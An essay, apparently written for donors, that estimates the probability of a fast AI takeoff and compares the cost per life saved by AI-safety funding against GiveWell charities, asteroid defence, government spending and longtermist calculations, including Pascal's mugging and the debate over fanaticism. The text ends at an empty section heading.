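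A surprising measurement is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose the model was right to give a speed-up this large a 4% chance. If the speed-up is real, METR reports a figure this high 80% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. The chance that it is real is then:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The model may have been wrong, as its makers now think. But using only the simulations that match METR's figure means treating that figure as certain, even though METR considers a wide range plausible.

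Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable doing so. One reason is that METR didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Another reason is that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that AI will then surpass experts in other fields. People who doubt that superintelligence is near often doubt that step.

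ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this can matter. In a model adapted from AI Futures', AI gets better at judging whether a higher test score reflects real usefulness. If this skill improves as fast as AI's other research skills, AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029.

Other commentators changed their forecasts after the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes new predictions from Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Forecasts that respond to the same report should not be counted as independent evidence. Suppose a reader starts at 20% and doubles the odds for each of four forecasters, reaching 80%. If all four are reacting to the same report, the reader should double the odds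 only once, which gives 33%, or perhaps a little more because each forecaster also knows other things. Counting a shared source several times exaggerates whatever it suggests, which at present makes a fast takeoff look too likely, though a flawed sceptical paper would have the opposite effect.

### Allow for a flawed argument

A model's result is the probability of an event if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

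P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability the argument gives for X, and P(X | not A) is the probability someone would give X if they learned that the argument was flawed.

They developed this for reports in which a disaster is judged extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Their figure for the chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

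The same formula lowers a high estimate. In Tadepalli's simulations, an intelligence explosion occurred 49% of the time. Suppose a reader gives the model a 50% chance of being sound, and would say 5% without it:

0.49 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.27

Quoting the simulation's 49% as the probability would therefore nearly double this reader's estimate. For the report on the one-in-a-billion disaster, the same mistake made the estimate a thousand times too low. In both cases, the error pulls the estimate towards the model's output.

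The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's figure (49%) | 0% | 2.5% | 85% | 45% |
| Trust in the model (50%) | 20% | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| Estimate without the model (5%) | 1% | 25% | 15% | 32% |

Tadepalli's result is 0% for the slowest efficiency progress and 85% for the fastest. Better data on the speed of that progress could therefore change the answer more than a long argument about the 5%.

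The trust figure is easier to judge in parts. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the particular model and the calculations. A reader might give an 80% chance that growth economics describes AI research well enough. If it does, the chance that Tadepalli's model is adequate might be 65%, since the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. The calculations might have a 95% chance of being right. Multiplying these gives 49%, close to the 50% in the example. The 95% may be too high, because a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

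The estimate without the model shouldn't be zero, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. It also shouldn't come from another model that uses the same data. A second argument helps only to the extent that it can be right when the first is wrong. If an independent model also gave 49%, and the reader trusted it equally, the chance that both were flawed would be 25%, and the combined estimate would rise from about 27% to 38%. If both relied on the same faulty measurement of efficiency, the estimate would stay near 27%. Several models of self-improvement use overlapping data on algorithmic progress, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

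### From an explosion to a fast takeoff

The 27% covers only a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research. A fast takeoff also requires the acceleration to be quick and its gains to extend to most other intellectual work. It could also happen in another way, for instance through a much better design for AI. If a reader gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance when there is a self-sustaining acceleration and 3% when there isn't, the total is:

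0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.03 ≈ 16%

Splitting the question into many steps can make the result too low. Suppose a takeoff requires five things, each with a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 8%. But they may have a common cause, such as AI research being easier than it looks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is easier, which would give each step a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that it isn't, which would give each step a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on average, but the chance of all five is now 30%. The remedy is to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and to raise its probability if they would be evidence for it.

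A cautious reader might give Tadepalli's model a 20% chance of being right, and an acceleration a 1% chance if the model is wrong. If that reader also gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance after an acceleration and 1% otherwise, the overall probability is 4%. A bolder reader who uses 80%, 15%, 80% and 5% for the same four inputs gets 37%. People on either side of the debate could defend figures outside this range, but they would need to say which input they reject.

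All these figures assume that nobody deliberately stops AI development, but governments or companies might, and a donor needs a probability that accounts for this. If there is a 20% chance that they prevent a fast takeoff that would otherwise happen, the probability falls from 16% to 13%. This adjustment has less support from forecasters' records than the others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

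## Turn the probability into a comparison of causes

Someone who has settled on a probability for a fast takeoff still has to decide whether a donation would do more good on that problem than on another. One way is to compare the cost of saving a life. The calculations below count only people alive now, so they leave out the future generations that many donors also care about.

### What a billion dollars might buy

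Suppose a donor has $1 billion for work that makes a fast takeoff less dangerous. The inputs are illustrative:

- 8.2 billion people are alive.
- A fast takeoff has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone.
- The $1 billion cuts that risk by 1% of its size, from 10% to 9.9%.

Only the population figure comes from counting. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, the expected number of lives saved is:

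8.2 billion × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 820,000

That is about $1,220 per life. If the chance of a takeoff is 0.1%, the money saves 8,200 lives, at about $122,000 each. The other probabilities in the table are the cautious, middle and bold estimates from the earlier examples.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,200 | $122,000 |
| 4% | 328,000 | $3,050 |
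| 10% | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 16% | 1.3 million | $760 |
| 37% | 3.0 million | $330 |

Even at 10%, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the donation prevents a catastrophe.

If another charity can save a life for $5,000, work on a fast takeoff is the better buy when the chance of a takeoff is above about 2.4%. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* has real figures to put in place of the $5,000. GiveWell researches charities and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones it finds, and it estimates what its grants from 2022 to 2024 achieved:

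| Programme | Cost per life saved | Break-even chance of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 3.5% |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 3.0% |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 | 2.7% |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 2.2% |

The cautious estimate of 4% narrowly passes all four tests. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise the break-even point against nets, because malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe loses 40, the break-even point rises from 2.2% to 3.3%.

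The other adjustment favours AI, because GiveWell's figures are averages and the next donation may do less good than the average one. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered grants at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its grants averaged about 16 times. If an extra donation for nets also does half as much good as the average, saving a life costs $11,000 and the break-even falls to 1.1%.

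### The same sum for asteroids

Suppose $1 billion could remove the one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid or comet wipes out humanity in the next century. The expected benefit would be 8,200 lives saved, at about $122,000 each. The figures are the same for a fast takeoff with a probability of 0.1%, because in both cases the money removes a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

The asteroid figure is too favourable because the risk is spread over a hundred years, and many people alive now would die of something else before an impact. A commenter on the blog post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* makes this point about any risk that stretches over a century. The average person alive today has perhaps 45 years left, so counting only people alive now would roughly double the cost. This adjustment matters much less for a takeoff within the next ten years.

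Preventing smaller impacts would add to the benefit. Undiscovered asteroids larger than 140 m have about a 1 in 360 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. To match malaria nets, the $1 billion would have to save about 182,000 lives, so the average impact would have to kill more than 60 million people. The true average is probably much lower, because most of these asteroids are not much larger than 140 m and most of the Earth's surface is sea or thinly populated land.

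### The weakest input

The 1% cut in risk has the least evidence behind it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which reviews ways to decide how much to pay for such work, rates randomised trials as "impossible". The result is as sensitive to this input as it is to the chance of a takeoff:

| Cut in the risk from $1 billion | Break-even chance of a fast takeoff, against nets |
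|---|---|
| 5% of its size | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 22% |
| 0.01% | None, even if a takeoff is certain |

The 1% could also be an average of good and bad results. Safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development, or a badly written law might push the work to less careful companies. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the $1 billion cuts the risk by 3% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 2%. The average is a 1% cut. If the two chances are swapped, the average is zero. One commenter on the same blog post thought it unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

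Another commenter thought returns would fall steeply because donors fund the best projects first, and guessed that additional donations would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars. If the 1% applies to the first billion, then after a tenfold fall the third row of the table would apply to today's donor.

A price that donors might accept can also be mistaken for an estimate of what the work costs. The blog post put the cost of general work on existential risk at between $125 and $1,250 per life. A commenter traced this range to a proposal that donors should pay $100 million to $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which doesn't show that anyone can deliver the reduction for that amount. The $1,220 in the example above is no better supported, because it also assumes that $1 billion buys a reduction of 0.01 percentage points (a 10% chance of takeoff, times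 a 10% chance of catastrophe, times a 1% cut).

Takeoff speed also affects this input. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study early failures and fix them, but people preparing for a fast one have to guess what the AI will be like. If $1 billion cuts the risk of a fast takeoff by only 0.2%, the break-even probability rises to 11%. The middle estimate of 16% is still above that, but the cautious estimate of 4% is below it, with a cost of about $15,000 per life saved.

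On the other hand, a fast takeoff could make a donation today more valuable. During a slow takeoff, governments and companies would probably spend far more on safety as the danger became obvious, so the donation would be a small part of the total, whereas before a fast takeoff it might be a large part of the little that was spent. Nobody has good data on which effect is bigger.

### If there is no fast takeoff

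Even without a fast takeoff, people might gradually hand control of armies, companies and power grids to AI systems they don't understand, or someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1% if there is no fast takeoff, and $1 billion of safety work also cuts this risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. Then even if a fast takeoff is impossible, the work saves 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,220 each.

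| Chance of a fast takeoff | Cost per life if AI is safe without one | Cost per life if AI carries a 1% risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No lives saved | $1,220 |
| 0.1% | $122,000 | $1,210 |
| 4% | $3,050 | $900 |
| 16% | $760 | $500 |

In the middle column, the result depends entirely on the chance of a fast takeoff. Every figure in the last column is better than GiveWell's, and raising the chance from zero to 16% lowers the cost by a factor of only about 2.4.

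Whether AI risk deserves priority only if a fast takeoff is likely therefore depends on how large someone thinks the risk is without one. If $1 billion cuts the total risk from AI by 1%, using the money this way does more good than spending it on malaria nets when that risk is above about 0.22%, however fast the takeoff. People who put the risk without a fast takeoff above that level can justify the spending even if a fast takeoff is unlikely, but people who put it far below that level need a fast takeoff to be likely enough to make up the difference.

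Forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of this line. The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 works out at about $3,200 per life. The sceptics in the later, smaller study gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, which works out at about $10,200 per life if the catastrophe kills everyone. Both costs are somewhat too low, since many people alive now will have died by 2100.

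The chance of a fast takeoff matters more for choosing between AI projects. Suppose one project helps only if there is a fast takeoff, such as a plan for shutting down a dangerous training run within hours. Another helps only if there isn't one, such as a licensing law that takes five years to pass. Each costs $1 billion and cuts the risk it addresses by 1%. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 4%, the emergency plan costs $3,050 per life saved and the law costs $1,270. If the chance is 16%, the plan costs $760 and the law costs $1,450. The plan saves lives at a lower cost than the law when the chance is above about 9%.

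### What a government would pay

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and they are willing to pay far more per life saved than GiveWell's donors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They argue that voters would reject a policy that demanded extreme sacrifices for the sake of future generations, but that the interests of people alive now are enough to justify much more spending.

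To value a statistical life, US agencies look at how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, often by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its lowest was about $7 million.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the three dangers to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

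They propose a package of measures that costs less than $400 billion over a decade, and suppose that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit to Americans in four steps:

1. The package saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year, with all the benefit at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.
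4. Americans alive today receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion.

The package passes even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost. If they also used their main value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost. They have little evidence for either reduction. For the smaller one, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

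Most of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for defence against pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The result is so a much better argument for pandemic defences than for AI safety. The $10 billion would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.036 percentage points to save lives as cheaply as malaria nets. AI work would then receive 3% of the budget but have to supply over a third of the cautious reduction of 0.1 points, or 7% of the more optimistic one.

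Passing a government's test also doesn't make the package a good choice for a donor. If it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life worldwide. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 points, the worldwide figure is $16,000, still about three times the figure for nets. Shulman and Thornley show that the package compares well with other government spending, such as transport and environmental rules. Similarly, spending $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-million asteroid risk costs about $3 million per American life, which is reasonable for the US government but poor value for someone choosing between charities.

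### How much of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He uses this to show that people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, without claiming that 4% was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

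Jones's model balances what people could consume today against their chance of living to enjoy the future. In the main case:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.

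Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, in which optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. All of these calculations leave out the value of future generations.

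But the main result in the March 2025 version of the paper fails a simple check. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000, so nobody who accepted these values would choose to pay $88,000 for it.

The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. In the equation for effectiveness, one unit of income is ten years' worth, while the value of life is 180 times a single year's consumption. This makes spending appear to cost a tenth of what it does. With the units matched, the first dollar spent in the main case yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the best level of spending is zero. With a 5% risk, which is within the range of experts' median answers that Jones cites, the first dollar yields about $2.10.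 The case for very large budgets therefore depends much more on the size of the risk, and on what money can do about it, than Jones's results suggest.

Jones also varied the time until the danger arrives. The recommended share of GDP was 16.9% a year with five years' warning and 10.2% with twenty. These figures have the same problem with units, but the effect of time is still clear. In the model, spending 10% of GDP every year removes 29% of the removable risk in five years and 75% in twenty. A longer warning helps only because it allows more years of spending. The model assumes that rushed spending is just as effective per dollar, which probably makes short warnings look less harmful than they are.

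None of these analyses measures how much safety money can buy, and their assumptions are very far apart:

| Analysis | Cut in the risk per $1 billion, as a share of its size | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 10% chance of takeoff | 1% | $1,220 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | 0.07% | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points | 0.014% | $80,000 |
| Jones, main case | 0.0012% | About $1 million |

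The first and last rows differ about 800-fold. Part of the gap is reasonable, because Shulman and Thornley average over hundreds of billions of dollars and Jones considers trillions, while a donor with $1 billion could choose to fund only the best projects. But Jones's formula includes no cheap opportunities at the start, and the worked example includes only cheap ones. A donor who doesn't know which is closer to the truth knows very little about the cost per life, even with a good estimate of the probability of a takeoff.

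### Comparing more than two causes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built models that put several causes on one scale. The first, in 2023, compared global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk by running 150,000 simulations with different values for each uncertain input. In most simulations, work on existential risk had no effect. In a few it prevented extinction, and in others it caused an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

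Over the long term, existential risk projects had the highest expected value, mainly because of rare simulations with enormous future populations. But the average switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilized only after billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities warned that the model was inadequate for definitive comparisons. The instability gives donors a reason to consider how often a project would help or do harm, not only its average value.

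In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes according to a newer model. The model distributes a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million. At each step, it scores funds for global health, animal welfare, AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy under 14 worldviews, which differ on questions such as how much animals and the far future matter and how much risk to accept. A fund's score falls as it receives money, because its best projects are already funded. The model then combines the worldviews in several ways, including a simulated negotiation, and averages the results.

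Many readers were most surprised by the share for animals. One commenter put it at 46% and doubted it made sense when AI might soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, in case AI caused a catastrophe or made the work pointless. The 40% was an informal judgement made after asking several people in the field. Raising it to 90% did not give AI safety much more money, because other assumptions, such as attitudes to risk and how fast returns fall, limited its share.

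In the earlier comparison, a 40% cut would raise the cost of saving a life with nets from $5,500 to about $9,200 and lower the break-even chance of a takeoff to 1.3%. That cut is probably too large for nets. A child saved from malaria this year benefits even if AI transforms the world in 2030, unless the result is a catastrophe. The worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at only 1%. The cut makes more sense for slow projects, such as a campaign that would take fifteen years to change farming.

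Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives three reasons for not spending everything on reducing AI risk: many of the projects are speculative, other charities help people who are suffering now, and even slight risk aversion favours spreading the money. The second reason is weak for someone who counts every life equally, since people AI might kill are alive now too. Diminishing returns are a better reason. If the first $50 million for AI safety saves lives at $1,220 each and the next $50 million at $12,200, a donor who cares only about the number of lives saved should switch to malaria nets once nets save lives at a lower cost, somewhere between those two figures.

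The organisation has since replaced the flat 40% with a separate adjustment for each fund, which can also be upward if AI would make that fund's work more effective. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* doesn't list the speed of a takeoff among the model's inputs. The uncertain inputs it lists include how to divide the total extinction risk between AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and how much particular projects can reduce that risk. Rethink Priorities therefore says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that it is less confident in the split between those three areas than in the rest of the allocation.

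## Decide whether small or disputed probabilities should count for less

Donors who also count future generations multiply the same small probabilities by a vastly larger number of people. For them, the case for AI work may depend less on how likely a fast takeoff is than on whether they should trust that calculation.

### What future generations add

The best-known calculation is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 (ten million billion) people could live lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

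If minds can also run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to 10^52 lives. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and still concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do 100 billion times as much good as saving a billion people. His inputs give a result ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because either result is far more good than a donor could do in any other way.

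Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. Their main estimate is 10^24 future lives. Their most cautious estimate is 10^14, which assumes that people stay on Earth for a million years. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and suppose that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Every $100 then does at least as much good as saving 100 lives on the cautious estimate, and a trillion lives on the main one. By comparison, they calculate that $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives.

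In the earlier example, a fast takeoff had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and $1 billion cut that risk by 1% of its size. Keeping those assumptions and changing only the number of lives at stake gives:

| Lives at stake | Chance of a fast takeoff at which AI work matches nets |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive now) | 2.2% |
| 10^14 | 1 in 550,000 |
| 10^16 | 1 in 55 million |
| 10^24 | 1 in 5.5 quadrillion |

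With 10^14 lives at stake, AI work would still come out far ahead if a sceptic cut a 10% estimate a thousandfold, to 0.01%. Almost no argument about feasibility could justify the confidence needed to reverse the result in the last row.

But high stakes don't make every project worthwhile. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, spending $100 on finding the remaining asteroids larger than 10 km saves only 0.00003 lives, far fewer than spending it on bed nets.

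All these figures give a life in a million years the same weight as a life today. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population would count for only about a century's worth of lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but most moral philosophers reject discounting people's wellbeing merely because they live later.

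Some people also think it is no loss if future people are never born, so extinction is bad mainly for those alive at the time. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not involve extinction. A dictator could use AI to stay in power permanently, and huge numbers of people would then live worse lives than they could have had.

### When the argument becomes a mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to give up his wallet. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has them and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

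If Pascal had thought the mugger a billion times less likely to keep the promise, the mugger could have promised a billion times more. However much Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger can always offset that doubt by promising more, which takes no effort.

The case for preparing for a fast takeoff is different if the chance of one is several percent. People based such estimates on models and measurements that could have given lower numbers, and they didn't first choose how many lives were at stake. A large programme also doesn't have to rely on minute odds. If the chance of a takeoff is 10%, spending the $1 billion in the example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles or a seat belt to drive 500, when the risk of death is one in a million.

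One donor's chance of making the difference is much smaller. A $5,500 donation, about the cost of saving a life with bed nets, would have a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is similar to the chance that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive will save your life. Greaves and MacAskill concede that few ordinary decisions depend on probabilities this small, and that the worry about tiny probabilities may be justified for individuals even if it isn't for society.

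EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such donations to voting, which people consider reasonable although one vote hardly ever decides an election. The comparison is partly fair, since it would be odd if the $1 billion programme were worthwhile but none of the about 180,000 donations of $5,500 that made it up were. But voters together always decide the election, whereas these donors together would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

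A donor can check whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging by repeating the calculation with only the people alive now. With a 4% chance of a takeoff, AI work narrowly beats nets on the earlier assumptions, so the case for it doesn't depend on a huge future population. With a one-in-a-million chance, saving a life through AI work costs about $122 million. Someone who gives at those odds because there might be 10^24 future people is in much the same position as Pascal, especially if they would answer any further doubt by imagining even more future people.

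The problem remains under realistic assumptions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger asks for a pint in a pub. He has no magic powers, and relies instead on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act affects it. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds that the case for longtermism is robust for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits. On some plausible views about the world, however, longtermism's advantage depends heavily on those probabilities.

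### Every rule for tiny chances has a cost

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that any sure good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently larger good. Most people find this view absurd, but it is hard to avoid.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years, then keeps offering more swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

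Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every swap, since that means giving up a certain good for almost certainly nothing. Refusing a swap is timid, because it means turning down a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the odds. A third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. A person who preferred the first ticket to the last could accept all the swaps, pay to return to the first ticket, and then repeat the process.

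Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option because he thinks the others are worse. In his main example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for speculative research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. On his view, the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

One of his arguments is about events that nobody can change. A common way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of a world in which x people ever live good lives is x ÷ (x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. A donor can give 100 people good lives for certain, or take a 10% chance of giving 2,000 people good lives.

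| Good lives in the distant past | Value added by the sure option | Value added by the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.067 | Sure option |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 | Gamble |

The donor would need to know how many people had lived well in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Other formulas can avoid this reversal, but Wilkinson argues that they often leave people unable to rank options, even when they know how they would rank them after learning more.

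In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that we live only once, so we don't take enough gambles for rare wins to compensate for the losses. Wilkinson replies that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, and that if countless people take such gambles, some will pay off. This reply is good when the gambles are independent, but weaker for a fast takeoff, because all the donors would be betting on the same event, and if it ended in extinction nobody could make up for it later.

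Monton's rule also has problems. If the cut-off is one in a billion, a donor should ignore the effect of giving $5,500 to AI safety, while someone deciding how to spend the combined $1 billion should take its effect seriously. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore a possibility no longer care how bad it would be or how small its probability is. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or makes preferences cyclical.

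Our feeling that a risk is too small to matter is also unreliable. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

All of the positions have uncomfortable implications, but for a fast takeoff, the choice between them matters mainly for individual donors and for people who think a takeoff is extremely unlikely. Any sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would be low enough that a several-percent chance of a takeoff and a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would still count.

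### A shaky probability is not a small one

A lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, and anyone can check the figure. A 10% estimate for a fast takeoff is a million times larger, but an equally informed person might say 1% or 40%. Monton's rule doesn't address that kind of doubt. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that a donor should be more hesitant to act on a probability when the reasoning behind it is less certain, even if the number is the same.

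Many people already choose this way. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

An ambiguity-averse donor might judge each option by the worst estimate that seems reasonable. If only people alive now count and the chance of a takeoff could be anything from 0.1% to 37%, AI work costs between $330 and $122,000 per life saved. The donor would compare the $122,000 with $5,500 for nets and choose nets. If 10^14 lives are at stake, the worst estimate for AI work falls to $10 per life, so the donor would choose AI work.

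Doubt about whether the money does good or harm has the opposite effect. If the donor's range includes the possibility that the money slightly increases the risk, a larger future population makes the worst case worse, and nets rank higher however many future people there might be.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that an altruist should worry about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in how much difference a donation makes. Nobody knows how high the risk of extinction is, and safety work may not make that risk any more uncertain. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though some philosophers defend it. Their first point seems right for someone who cares only about the outcome, but it doesn't tell a donor how to estimate a probability when the evidence is poor.

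Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, addressed that problem in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that donors should treat a rough calculation like a noisy measurement and combine it with what they already know about similar projects. If both have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (new estimate − prior)

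w = (spread of the prior)² ÷ [(spread of the prior)² + (error in the estimate)²]

Suppose that the true values of well-chosen projects average 1, the value assigned to nets, with a standard deviation of 1. In the earlier example, AI work cost $1,220 per life, which made it 4.5 times as good as nets. By Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, it is 4,000 times as good.

| New estimate | Likely error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
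|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 50% | 2.75 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.7% | 1.16 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.000006% | 1.0003 |

When the likely error in a claim grows in proportion to the claim's size, the largest claims change a donor's view the least. Karnofsky offered this as a solution to Pascal's mugging, because the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

The adjustment also corrects for the optimizer's curse. If ten projects are all as good as nets, which count as 1, and estimates of them have a typical error of 0.5, the highest estimate will average about 1.8. A donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore usually be disappointed, even if nobody was biased. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that informal comparisons have the same problem.

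However, the last row of the table depends heavily on the bell-shaped prior, under which it is practically impossible, before considering the evidence, for a project to be 4,000 times as good as nets. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is that good and the rest are as good as nets. If an exceptional project is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to get a very high estimate, a project with that estimate has about a 1% chance of being exceptional, and its expected value is about 41 times that of nets.

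Karnofsky's argument is a strong reason not to take a figure like 4,000 at face value. How far to lower it depends on how rare exceptional opportunities are, and donors have little evidence about that.

### How long the future would last

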